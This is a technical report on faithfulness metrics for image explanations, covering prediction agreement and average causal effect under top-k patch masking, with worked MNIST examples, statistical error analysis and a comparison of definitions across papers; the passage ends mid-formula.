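# Evaluating image explanations by keeping only the top-k patches: prediction agreement and average causal effect

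## What is tested when only the top-k patches are kept

An image classifier is a trained model that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class in a fixed list. It first computes a raw score $S_c$ for every class $c$, then uses the softmax formula to turn the scores into probabilities that add up to one: $P_c = \exp(S_c) / \sum_j \exp(S_j)$. The class with the highest probability is the top class, which is normally treated as the classifier's answer. For example, a classifier for the handwritten digits 3 and 8 might return 0.97 for "8" and 0.03 for "3", but these probabilities don't show which strokes of the digit produced the answer.

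A common way to explain an image classifier's prediction is a saliency map, which scores each pixel or patch by its importance to the prediction. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ranked the pixels of an image by their influence on the class score $S_c$. Their method takes the absolute value of the derivative of $S_c$ with respect to each pixel and, for colour images, keeps the largest value across the three channels. A large value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map, which is usually viewed as a heat map. Later methods compute the scores differently, but many of them also produce a grid of scores over the image.

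A heat map that highlights the right object is easy to believe. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared such maps with the output of edge detectors, which mark sharp transitions in an image without using a classifier, and found that the two looked very similar for some saliency methods. A viewer could therefore mistake the outline of a bird for the reason a classifier answered "bird", even when the outline carries no information about the classifier. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did to reach its prediction. The paper is about language processing, but the same distinction applies to images.

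An explanation can also look wrong but be faithful. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a classifier that scored well on horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of photographs. Its heat map for a horse picture concentrated on the lower left corner, away from the horse. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's support for "horse" weakened markedly, and when they added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the answer changed from "car" to "horse". The map had correctly shown a flaw in the classifier, its reliance on the tag. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) reports a similar case, in which a classifier was deliberately trained on 20 pictures where every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. It answered "wolf" wherever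 there was snow or a light background at the bottom. Of 27 people, 10 trusted it before they saw explanations of its predictions, and 3 did afterwards.

These are the useful explanations, but anyone who judged them by how sensible they look would have rated them lower. Judging by eye is still common. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 conference papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look reasonable.

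### The test on one digit

Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input matter, and such a claim can be tested. The test covered in this report is to keep the k patches that the explanation ranks highest, blank out everything else, and run the classifier again. For example, each image in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28×28 grey pixels. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) divides each image into a 7×7 grid, which gives 49 patches of 4×4 pixels.

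1. Run the classifier on the whole digit and note the probabilities. Suppose it returns 0.97 for "8".
2. Use the explanation to give each of the 49 patches a score.
3. Take the $k$ patches with the highest scores. With $k = 4$ these cover 64 pixels, about 8% of the image.
4. Make a 7×7 grid with a one for each chosen patch and a zero for each of the others, enlarge it to 28×28 by repeating every entry over its own 4×4 block, and multiply it with the image pixel by pixel. The four chosen patches stay as they were. The other 45 become zero, which on MNIST is the black of the background.
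5. Run the same classifier on the result and compare. If it returns, say, 0.90 for "8", four patches were enough to reproduce the answer. If it returns "3", the explanation has failed on this image.

Prediction agreement is the fraction of images whose top class stays the same when only the top-$k$ patches are kept. The average causal effect (ACE) is how much more of the top class's probability these patches preserve, on average, than $k$ randomly drawn patches.

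Chen and colleagues would let the user choose $k$, which strongly affects how demanding the test is. At $k = 49$, all 49 patches are kept and even a worthless explanation passes, so a score reported without $k$ means very little.

The saliency map scores every pixel, but the test keeps whole patches. Chen and colleagues say only that patches are easier to look at. *From Pixels to Perception* (Vandenhirtz and Vogt, 2025) gives a better reason. A mask of evenly spaced single pixels can hide 80% of an image and leave predictive performance about the same, because the remaining pixels still show the whole scene in outline. Such a mask passes a keep-only test but explains nothing. Vandenhirtz and Vogt also reject fixed patches, because a grid ignores what the image contains, and instead use irregular regions that follow the content. The objection is fair, since a 4×4 grid cuts through pen strokes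 wherever its lines fall. However, any $k$ patches in a grid cover the same number of pixels, which makes it simple to compare them with $k$ random patches.

### Where the ranking comes from

A saliency map of pixel scores must be converted to patch scores before the test. Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, average the scores within each patch and then take the $k$ patches with the highest averages. This averaging favours some maps over others. A patch with one pixel at 1.0 and fifteen at zero averages 0.0625, so it ranks below a patch with all sixteen pixels at 0.1. A method that concentrates its scores on isolated pixels can therefore drop in the ranking for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. If a method produces signed scores, positive and negative scores in the same patch also cancel.

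The $k$ patches can also be chosen by a selector, a second network trained to pick the patches that form the explanation for each image. L2X, the selector of Chen and colleagues, takes in the image and returns one weight per patch, and the $k$ patches with the largest weights become the explanation. It is trained to choose patches from which another network can predict the classifier's output. There are 211,876 ways to choose 4 patches out of 49, and more than 450 million ways to choose 8, so summing over all of them in training is impractical. Choosing a subset is also a discrete step, so it has no derivative to use in training. Chen and colleagues avoid both problems by replacing the hard choice, only during training, with a smooth random approximation called the Gumbel-softmax trick.

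A gradient saliency map is computed directly from the classifier, one image at a time, without extra training, while a selector learns from many images which patches to pick. Their outputs also differ. A saliency map grades the patches, which Nauta and colleagues class as a heat map, while a selector makes a yes-or-no selection, which they class as "localization". The test reduces every explanation to a yes-or-no selection, which discards much of the information in a saliency map. Two maps with the same top four patches get the same result at $k = 4$, even if they grade the other 45 differently.

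A saliency map scores pixels or patches separately, but the test keeps the highest-scoring ones together. This works well if the contributions of different parts are roughly independent. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption behind heat-map explanations in general, but do not endorse it. Two neighbouring patches on the same stroke may both score high and carry nearly the same information, when a lower-ranked patch from elsewhere in the digit would have added more. L2X does not build in this assumption, because its training evaluates whole sets of patches. Its training also closely resembles the test, since both concern what a network can predict from $k$ patches surrounded by zeros. A selector's good result is therefore partly due to training that a gradient map does not receive.

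### Four versions of the same image

In the notation for the two scores, $x$ is the full image and $s$ is the set of $k$ selected patches. The test procedure and its variants use four images.

| Name | Symbol | Patches left unchanged | Number on MNIST at k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | $x$ | all | 49 |
| Kept image | $x_s$ | the $k$ selected patches | 4 |
| Complement image | $x_{\bar{s}}$ | all except the selected patches | 45 |
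| Random-patch image | $x_{rand}$ | $k$ patches drawn uniformly at random | 4 |

$P(y \mid x_s)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $y$ when its input is the kept image. An ordinary classifier needs a value for each of its 784 inputs, so Chen and colleagues use zeros for the patches that were not selected. They acknowledge that the output only approximates a prediction based on the selected patches alone, which the notation could be taken to mean.

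Patches are sufficient if keeping them alone preserves the prediction, and necessary if removing them changes it. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) formalizes both ideas. In a house with two unlocked doors, the front door is sufficient for getting in but not necessary, because you can also use the back door.

Keeping only the top-k patches (the kept image) tests whether they are sufficient for the classifier's original answer, while removing them (the complement image) tests whether they are necessary. Prediction agreement and ACE both use the kept image. Panda and colleagues evaluate their selector by keeping the patches it picks, even though they train it on the complement image to pick patches whose removal lowers the classifier's confidence in its original answer.

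### From film reviews to vision transformers

Chen and colleagues introduced prediction agreement in 2018 under the name post-hoc accuracy, and they used it first on text and later in the same paper on the digits. For the text test, they kept ten words of a film review, replaced the others with zero padding, and checked whether a sentiment classifier still gave its original classification. Panda and colleagues adopted the score in 2021 and added ACE, with its random-patch image, for evidence that the selected patches causally influence the output. *Causality for Inherently Explainable Transformers* (Khanal, Brodie and colleagues, 2022) applied both scores to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Its system, CAT-XPLAIN, adds one learned element to that sequence and uses its output to choose the top patches, so a single network both classifies the image and selects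 the patches. The procedure is still used under other names. *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2026) keeps the top 10% of patches in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, and sets the rest to zero. It divides the probability of the predicted class after masking by its probability before masking, without a comparison to random patches.

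### Why researchers like the test

The reference is the classifier's own prediction on the full image, so nobody has to label images or draw boxes around objects. This saves money, but Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for it on principle. People need explanations of wrong predictions as much as of right ones, and a test that relies on correct labels biases the evaluation towards what the model should have done. If the classifier mistakes an 8 for a 3, the kept patches should also lead it to predict 3. By the same reasoning, Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human ratings of explanation quality. Someone who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

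The test also needs no gradients. It uses the classifier's output probabilities, so an outside evaluator can run it on a model whose weights are secret. Panda and colleagues claim the same advantage for their selector, and add that avoiding gradients helps privacy because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from them. Their claim to avoid gradients is open to some doubt, because the loss they minimise contains the classifier's output on an image that the selector has masked, and training the selector by ordinary gradient descent on such a loss requires passing gradients back through the classifier.

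Finally, the test takes little computation. For each image, the classifier runs once on the full version, once on the version with only the kept patches and, for ACE, once on the version with random patches. For the 1,984 test images of 3s and 8s that Chen and colleagues used, that comes to 5,952 runs of a very small network. Vandenhirtz and Vogt use insertion and deletion tests, which add or black out the most important pixels step by step and require a new run at every step to track the prediction.

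## Prediction agreement: how often the classifier gives the same answer

Chen and colleagues define prediction agreement as a kind of accuracy. They let the classifier label every test example from the full input, then measure how often its answers on the masked inputs match those labels. They call the result post-hoc accuracy because the calculation comes after the selection of features. Panda and colleagues write it as a formula, which Khanal and colleagues restate with an explicit indicator function, $\mathbb{1}$:

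$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_y P(y \mid x) = \arg\max_y P(y \mid x_s)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of test images and $\arg\max$ picks the class with the highest probability. The indicator equals one if the two classes match and zero if they don't. The table applies the formula to six invented images of 3s and 8s.

| Image | True digit | Answer on full image | Its probability, full image | Its probability, kept image | Answer on kept image | Match |
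|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 3 | 1 |

Five of the six answers match, so agreement is 5/6, or 0.83.

Image 5 is an 8 that the classifier classifies as a 3, and it counts as a match because the kept patches lead to the same wrong answer. Scoring the kept images against the true digits would give only 4/6 and would count the classifier's mistake against the explanation. Chen and colleagues include such cases. They print four film reviews with the words L2X picked, and the classifier had misclassified two of them.

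*Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) and *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) also take the model's own output on the full input as the reference.

### Other names for the score

*Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation* (Liang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) reports prediction agreement as a percentage and calls it "fidelity of the selected features", or FS-M. Researchers who work on graph neural networks, which process nodes and the links between them, use a related measure called Fidelity−. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) defines it as the loss of accuracy when the model sees only the important part of the graph, with the original prediction counted as the correct answer. Fidelity− is therefore one minus prediction agreement, so lower values are better. *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware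 Detection* (2026) still uses the name.

Metrics with the same name can use different references. *GInX-Eval* (2023) checks the answers on the full image and the kept image against the true label, then takes the absolute difference. With two classes, this is equivalent to comparing the answers with each other, because any change makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. With ten classes, a classifier might call a 5 a "6" on the full image and an "8" on the kept image. Both answers are wrong, so the difference is zero and the explanation gets a perfect score even though the answer changed. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists the choice between predicted and true class among the design decisions that affect such tests.

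Language researchers often report "sufficiency" instead, as in the benchmark *ERASER* (2019). Sufficiency is similar to prediction agreement, but it measures the probability of the predicted class rather than whether that class remains the top prediction.

### What a worthless explanation scores

A classifier may answer "3" for every heavily masked image because such images look unlike its training data. Agreement then equals the share of full images that it also classifies as "3", which is about one half in a balanced two-class task. If a classifier finds no tumour in 90% of full scans and none in any masked scan, agreement is 0.90 regardless of which patches the explanations select.

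Some published scores are close to one half. Panda and colleagues report 0.558 for a gradient saliency map on T-shirts and shoes with four patches kept, and 0.510 for L2X on birds and trucks with 20% of the pixels kept. Liang and colleagues kept ten words of each film review and measured 50.17% for SHAP, which divides a prediction among the parts of the input by a rule from game theory, and 40.50% for another method, INFD. A score can fall below one half if the classifier defaults to the class it predicted less often on the full inputs, or if the kept words favour the opposite class. The averages alone don't show which of these happened.

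Reporting agreement by class helps show when masking shifts predictions toward one class. Suppose the classifier originally labels 500 images as 3 and 500 as 8. If it predicts 3 for every masked image, overall agreement is 0.50, but agreement is 1.00 for the 3s and 0.00 for the 8s. A smaller shift is harder to detect from the overall score, because agreement of 1.00 for the 3s and 0.60 for the 8s still averages to a respectable 0.80.

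*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) found this kind of bias in Wikipedia comments. People had marked the words that made a comment a personal attack, averaging 35% of the words in attacks and under 5% in harmless comments. But the model answers "no attack" even when the text is empty, so the marked words appeared more sufficient for the harmless comments, with a polite sign-off scoring 0.971 out of 1.

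The equivalent check for images takes one extra run of the classifier, on a completely blank image. Every image has the same blank version, so the classifier gives the same answer for all of them, and agreement at $k = 0$ is the share of images that originally got that answer. This share is easy to report beside the main score, but it may still miss a bias that appears only once a few patches are present.

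Carton and colleagues also use the empty input to correct the probabilities. Let $d$ be the fall in the predicted class's probability when only the selected part remains, and $d_0$ the fall when nothing remains, with any rise counted as zero. Their normalized sufficiency then simplifies to

$$1 - \frac{d}{d_0}$$

which they clip to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the blank image gets 0.80 for "3" and 0.20 for "8". In the table above, image 1 loses 0.07 of a possible 0.77 and scores 0.91. Image 3 loses only 0.04, but it had only 0.18 to lose, so it scores 0.78. The correction reverses their order. It also breaks down on image 5, where the blank image gives "3" a higher probability than the full image does, so that $d_0$ is zero. When Carton and colleagues applied it to the Wikipedia comments, the advantage of the harmless class disappeared, and its marked words turned out to be barely more informative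 than an empty text. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) adopts the same formula, and *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) still uses it, with a fully masked text as the baseline.

Agreement itself can be corrected for chance with Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two raters who sort the same items. Chen, Panda, Khanal and their colleagues don't report it, so the calculation here is only an illustration. With $a$ for agreement,

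$$\kappa = \frac{a - e}{1 - e}, \qquad e = \sum_c p_c\, q_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of full images that the classifier assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of kept images. The tumour classifier has $a = 0.90$ and $e = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.90$, so its kappa is zero. When the original answers split evenly between two classes, $e$ is always one half and kappa is $2a - 1$. On that assumption the 0.558 for the saliency map becomes 0.116, while an agreement of 0.958 becomes 0.916. A high kappa means that the kept images carry information about the original answers. It doesn't mean that the explanation chose its patches well, since random patches might carry just as much.

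### What the threshold hides

A two-class classifier chooses the class with a probability above 0.5. Image 2 therefore counts as a full match even though its probability falls from 0.99 to 0.51, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a complete failure. With ten classes, the top class can have a probability only slightly above 0.10, so even larger falls can still count as matches.

The obvious remedy is to average the probability that the classifier assigns to the original top class when given only the top-k patches. For the six images this mean is 0.68, compared with 0.93 on the full images. If a better explanation of image 2 raised its probability from 0.51 to 0.98, the mean would rise to 0.76, while agreement would stay at 0.83. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* calls the probability version of fidelity more sensitive, and *PowerGraph* (2024) prefers it as more precise. Both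 papers discuss removing important parts, but the same reasoning applies to keeping them.

A classifier's probabilities depend on how confident it tends to be, which can vary without any change in its answers. In a two-class task, the softmax probability depends only on the gap between the two raw scores. A gap of 4.6 on the full image gives a probability of 0.99, and a gap of 2.2 on the kept image gives 0.90. If an engineer halves all the raw scores, a common way to reduce overconfidence, these probabilities become 0.91 and 0.75. The fall in probability grows from 0.09 to 0.16, but the answers don't change, so agreement stays the same. Agreement is therefore the safer number for comparing classifiers with different levels of confidence.

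Carton and colleagues show that the two kinds of measure can disagree, although they compare answers with the true labels. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, sufficiency was 0.85, which suggests some loss of information, but accuracy rose when the model saw only the marked sentences. On film-review snippets, sufficiency was almost the same, but accuracy fell. Neither measure can replace the other, and reporting both requires no extra runs of the classifier.

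### From a single k to a curve

Agreement depends on $k$, so a score at one value doesn't show how agreement changes as more patches are kept. Khanal and colleagues measured agreement at four values for a selector that explains a vision transformer. On MNIST, with 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of the patches kept, agreement was 0.744, 0.891, 0.952 and 0.969. On photographs of birds and trucks, it was 0.702, 0.779, 0.774 and 0.778. Agreement on the photographs did not improve between 10% and 50%, but it must reach 1 when all the patches are present, so about 22% of the answers must still change as the remaining half of the patches is added.

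The insertion curve does the same with probabilities. *RISE* (2018) proposed it as a measure of how quickly the probability of a class rises as pixels enter the image in order of importance. The usual summary is the area under the curve. *LAYER* (2025), which ranks layers of tissue in medical images, starts from an empty image, adds one layer at a time and applies the trapezoid rule to the classifier's raw score:

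$$\text{AUC}_{ins} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{i_{k-1} + i_k}{2}$$

Here $i_k$ is the output after $k$ additions and $K$ is the total number of parts. The next table applies the formula to two invented explanations of one image with four patches, using probabilities.

| | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
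| Explanation B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

At $k = 2$ explanation A is slightly ahead, but B has the larger area because most of its effect comes from its first patch. Prediction agreement is the same for both, since each keeps the top class from the first patch onwards.

Curves also cross in real experiments. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) compared its own masks with an occlusion method, which scores each region by how much the output changes when that region is covered. The occlusion curve overtook the other once about 60% of the pixels had been restored, so which method scores higher depends on how many pixels are restored. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) avoids choosing a single threshold by masking patches at thresholds from 0 to 100% in steps of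 five percentage points.

The area under the curve gives little weight to the first few patches. If we assume that the MNIST curve of Khanal and colleagues starts at 0.5 and ends at 1, its area is about 0.94. More than half of that comes from the stretch where at least half the image is visible, and almost any ranking does well there. This may partly explain why areas are often similar. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) compared seven explanation methods for vision transformers on a set of everyday scenes, and all seven had insertion areas between 0.515 and 0.518. On average drop, another measure of lost confidence, the same methods ranged from 0.027 to 0.134. For a four-patch explanation, the left end of the curve matters most, and it is better to report those values than to combine them into an area.

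### Sampling error

Each image either matches or doesn't, so agreement is a proportion and its standard error follows from the usual formula, $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. For the 0.958 that Chen and colleagues report for L2X on 1,984 images:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.958 \times 0.042}{1984}} \approx 0.0045$$

A 95% interval runs from about 0.949 to 0.967. On 100 images the standard error would be 0.020, so differences of one or two percentage points would mean little. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) used 100 samples per dataset for its insertion areas. Three of the methods it tested scored 0.978, 0.976 and 0.973 on MNIST, and these scores are too close to rank the methods.

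The formula covers only the sampling error from the choice of test images. A selector also varies between training runs. Over five training runs at $k = 4$ on MNIST, Panda and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.008 for L2X, nearly twice the sampling error above. The result of a single run on a large test set can therefore look more precise than it is.

Two explanation methods are usually tested on the same images, so the comparison depends on the images where only one of them succeeds. Suppose method A scores 0.958 and method B 0.950 on the 1,984 images, a gap of 16 images. If A alone succeeds on 20 images and B alone on 4, the gap is more than three standard errors. If the counts are 60 and 44, it is about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance. The agreement scores are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell which case applies if a paper reports only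 the scores.

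## Average causal effect: comparison with randomly chosen patches

High prediction agreement means little if any handful of patches would have given the classifier enough to go on. ACE therefore compares the selected patches with random ones. For a single image, Panda and colleagues define the individual causal effect (ICE) as

$$\text{ICE}(x) = P(y \mid x_s) - P(y \mid x_{rand})$$

ACE is the mean of these differences over the test images:

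$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \left[P(y \mid x_s) - P(y \mid x_{rand})\right]$$

Khanal and colleagues use the same formula and draw the random patches uniformly, so every part of the image is equally likely to be chosen. The next table shows the six invented 3s and 8s again, with a random-patch image added for each. Here $y$ is the classifier's answer on the full image.

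| Image | True digit | Answer on full image | Its probability, kept image | Its probability, random-patch image | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0.51 | 0.60 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Mean | | | 0.677 | 0.532 | 0.145 |

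ACE is 0.145. Image 2 counted as a match for prediction agreement, but its individual effect is negative because the random patches supported the classifier's answer more than the selected ones did. The same subtraction works for agreement. The selected patches reproduce the classifier's answer on five of the six images and the random patches on four, a gain of 0.17.

### The class and the number of draws

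Neither paper specifies whether $y$ is the predicted class or the true class. The choice matters only for images that the classifier gets wrong, which in the table is only image 5. If $y$ is the true class, the two probabilities for image 5 become 0.20 and 0.48, its effect changes from 0.28 to −0.28, and ACE falls from 0.145 to 0.05.

In a two-class task, switching the class reverses the sign of the effect on a misclassified image, so the two versions of ACE can differ by at most twice the classifier's error rate. The digit classifier of Panda and colleagues has an accuracy of 99.74%, so the difference is at most 0.005. The bird-and-truck classifier of Khanal and colleagues has an accuracy of 89.5%, so the difference could be up to 0.21. It is probably much smaller, since the maximum requires an effect of 1 or −1 on every misclassified image. But the ACE values for Khanal and colleagues'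 selector on these photographs are only about 0.1, so even a difference of 0.02 would be noticeable. The predicted class is the better choice, for the same reason as with agreement.

Both papers also leave out how many random-patch images they draw for each test image. One draw may happen to include a telling stroke and the next may land on empty background. Suppose that for one image the probability varies between draws with a standard deviation $\sigma_r$ of 0.30, and that the true effects vary between images with a standard deviation $\sigma_b$ of 0.25. With $m$ draws for each of $n$ images, the standard error of ACE is

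$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_r^2/m}{n}}$$

| Draws per image | Error in one image's effect | Standard error of ACE, 100 images | Standard error of ACE, 1,984 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.039 | 0.0088 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.027 | 0.0060 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.0057 |

A single draw is tolerable for the average over a large test set, but it makes the effect on any one image nearly meaningless. Ten draws remove most of the avoidable noise in the average. The remaining noise comes from differences between images, and only a larger test set can reduce it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) used 100 random pixel orderings for a related test, took their mean score as the random baseline, and gave a 95% interval around it. Under the assumptions above, 100 draws are more than necessary for the average but about right for judging single images.

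Comparisons between two explanation methods should use the same random-patch images for both, because the noise from the random draws then cancels exactly. Drawing a separate random set of patches per image for each method would add a standard error of about 0.0095 to the difference between the methods on 1,984 images.

The individual effects are also worth testing directly. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) does this for time series. It reveals parts of the input in order of importance and then in random order, measures the gap between the two curves for each of 30 series, and applies a t-test to the gaps. The mean gap was 0.271, with a t-value of 3.29. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.45 between series, so although the average was clearly positive, the random order probably did as well as the importance order, or better, on some series.

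### In what sense the score is causal

A classifier can process the image with only its top-k patches kept and then the same image with only random patches kept. Nothing carries over from the first run to the second, so both outcomes are available for every image. Hidden factors can't distort the comparison, because the experimenter sets every pixel and the output depends only on the pixels. In a medical trial, each patient receives either the drug or the placebo, and nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on the other, so researchers assign the treatments at random and compare group averages.

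Structural causal models provide the formal basis for calling this effect causal. Such a model lists variables and the function that computes each one from its direct causes. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, point out that a feedforward network has this form, since each layer is a function of the layer before. Substituting each layer into the next removes the hidden layers and leaves a model in which the inputs are the direct causes of the outputs.

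Panda and colleagues use the same model with patches as the inputs, and assume that pixels depend only on other pixels in their own patch. This is false for photographs, because if one patch shows half a wheel, a neighboring patch probably shows the other half. But ACE doesn't need the assumption because, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues observe, someone can paint over one part of a picture without changing the pixels around it.

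ACE measures only the effect of replacing patches with zero. Blurring the same patches could have a different effect. For a breast MRI classifier in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, removing patches in random order gave an area under the curve of 0.355 when the patches were blacked out and 0.512 when the transformer left them out of its computation.

ACE also has no untreated group. With $k = 4$, both images have 45 of their 49 patches set to zero, and they differ only in which four remain. The closest thing to a placebo is the blank image, $x_\varnothing$. Adding and subtracting its probability gives

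$$\text{ICE} = \left[P(y \mid x_s) - P(y \mid x_\varnothing)\right] - \left[P(y \mid x_{rand}) - P(y \mid x_\varnothing)\right]$$

The first bracket is the effect of revealing the selected patches, and the second is the effect of revealing random ones. Comparing them is like running a trial in which some patients get the drug their doctor prescribed and others get a random drug from the same shelf. The trial would measure the value of the doctor's choice, so the result would be zero if every drug worked equally well, however effective the drugs were.

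### An older score with the same name

Chattopadhyay and colleagues had already used the name "average causal effect" for a different quantity, and Balasubramanian is an author of both papers. Panda and colleagues call their own version a variant. The textbook definition, for a cause that is either present or absent, is $\mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x=1)] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x=0)]$, where $do$ means that an experimenter sets the variable instead of just observing it. A pixel can take many values, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues define the effect of setting one input neuron $x_i$ to a value $\alpha$ as

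$$\text{ACE}^{y}_{do(x_i=\alpha)} = \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i=\alpha)] - \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\left[\mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i)]\right]$$

The first term is the average output when $x_i$ equals $\alpha$ and the other inputs vary as they do in the data. The second is the baseline, which averages the first term over the neuron's range, with every value equally likely. For example, a network might multiply two inputs, $y = ab$, where $a$ ranges from 0 to 1 and $b$ averages 0.5 in the data. Setting $a$ to 0.8 gives an average output of 0.40. The baseline is 0.25, so the effect is 0.15. Setting $a$ to 0.2 gives an effect of −0.15.

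| | Chattopadhyay and colleagues | Panda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the experimenter sets | One input neuron, to a chosen value | All patches outside the selection, to zero |
| Comparison | The average over all values of that neuron | The same image with $k$ random patches kept |
| What the average covers | The values of the other inputs | The test images |
| What the number describes | One input's effect on one output | How well an explanation method selects patches |

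The older ACE is an explanation, since it assigns a number to each input, while the newer one evaluates explanations. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the older one on synthetic sequences in which the first three values decide the class. It assigned no effect to the third value, which looked like an error. They then replaced each value in turn with noise in a million test sequences. This changed 1,956 predictions for the first value, 9 for the second and none for the third. The trained network was not using the third value, so the method's result was correct.

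They avoided a fixed baseline such as zero because earlier work had shown that attributions based on one can change when the inputs are only shifted or rescaled. Panda and colleagues did use zeros, but their random-patch image offsets part of the problem because it has as many blanked patches as the image that keeps the selected patches.

Later papers mostly keep the older meaning. *Contrastive ACE* (2021) repeats the definition with the averaged baseline. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) compares the chosen value with a specific baseline value, and separates an input's direct effect from its effect through other inputs. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) describes the older baseline as the expected output with no intervention, which differs from the original definition. ACE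 values from different papers are therefore hard to compare without checking the formulas.

### The case for and against the name

The newer score, average causal effect, has a better claim to the word "causal" than many measures that use it. It is computed by intervening on the classifier's input and comparing two outcomes for the same image, with randomly chosen patches as the comparison group.

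The main objection is that a patch surrounded by zeros may not have the same effect as it does in the intact image. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) argues this for vision transformers, where each patch's internal representation gathers information from other patches layer by layer. A blank image has no such information to provide. The paper's alternative, CAAP, runs the classifier on the full image and on a blank one, copies one patch's internal activations from the first run into the second over roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and records the class score. The copied activations already include information the patch gathered from its surroundings.

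On one large vision transformer, CAAP scored 73.4 on insertion, against 71.4 for the next best method. But insertion reveals patches on a blurred image, so it is an input-level test of the kind that Izadi and colleagues criticise, and its results can't show whether such tests assess patches incorrectly. Their objection is also strongest for single patches, because keeping four or eight patches together restores some of the context.

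The name "average causal effect" is fair if it means the effect on this classifier of keeping these patches instead of random ones, with everything else set to zero. It is misleading if readers think it means the effect of the patches within the intact image, or a causal relation in the photographed scene. For example, the source tag on the horse pictures had a large effect on the classifier, even though it had no effect on the horse itself. "Gain over random patches" would be a plainer name.

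### Upper limit, zero point and dependence on k

A probability can't exceed one, so ACE can't exceed one minus the mean probability on the random-patch images. For the six invented images this limit is 0.468. In a two-class task where random patches leave the classifier near 0.5, even a perfect explanation gets an ACE of only about 0.5. A published ACE of 0.35 on the digits is therefore much closer to the limit than it would be if ACE could reach one.

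Dividing ACE by its ceiling gives the share of the possible gain that the explanation achieved. For the invented images, this is 0.145/0.468, or 0.31. Forecasters call this kind of ratio a skill score. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023) reports skill scores for explanations in climate science, using a randomly drawn map as the reference.

The ceiling depends on $k$. When $k$ reaches 49, the kept image and the random-patch image are both the full image, so ACE is exactly zero. It is also zero at $k = 0$, where both are blank. In between, it depends on how easily random patches find the evidence. Suppose 6 of the 49 patches are decisive, and the classifier gives its original answer a probability of 0.95 if it sees at least one of them and 0.50 otherwise. The probability that $k$ random patches include at least one decisive patch is

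$$1 - \binom{43}{k} \Big/ \binom{49}{k}$$

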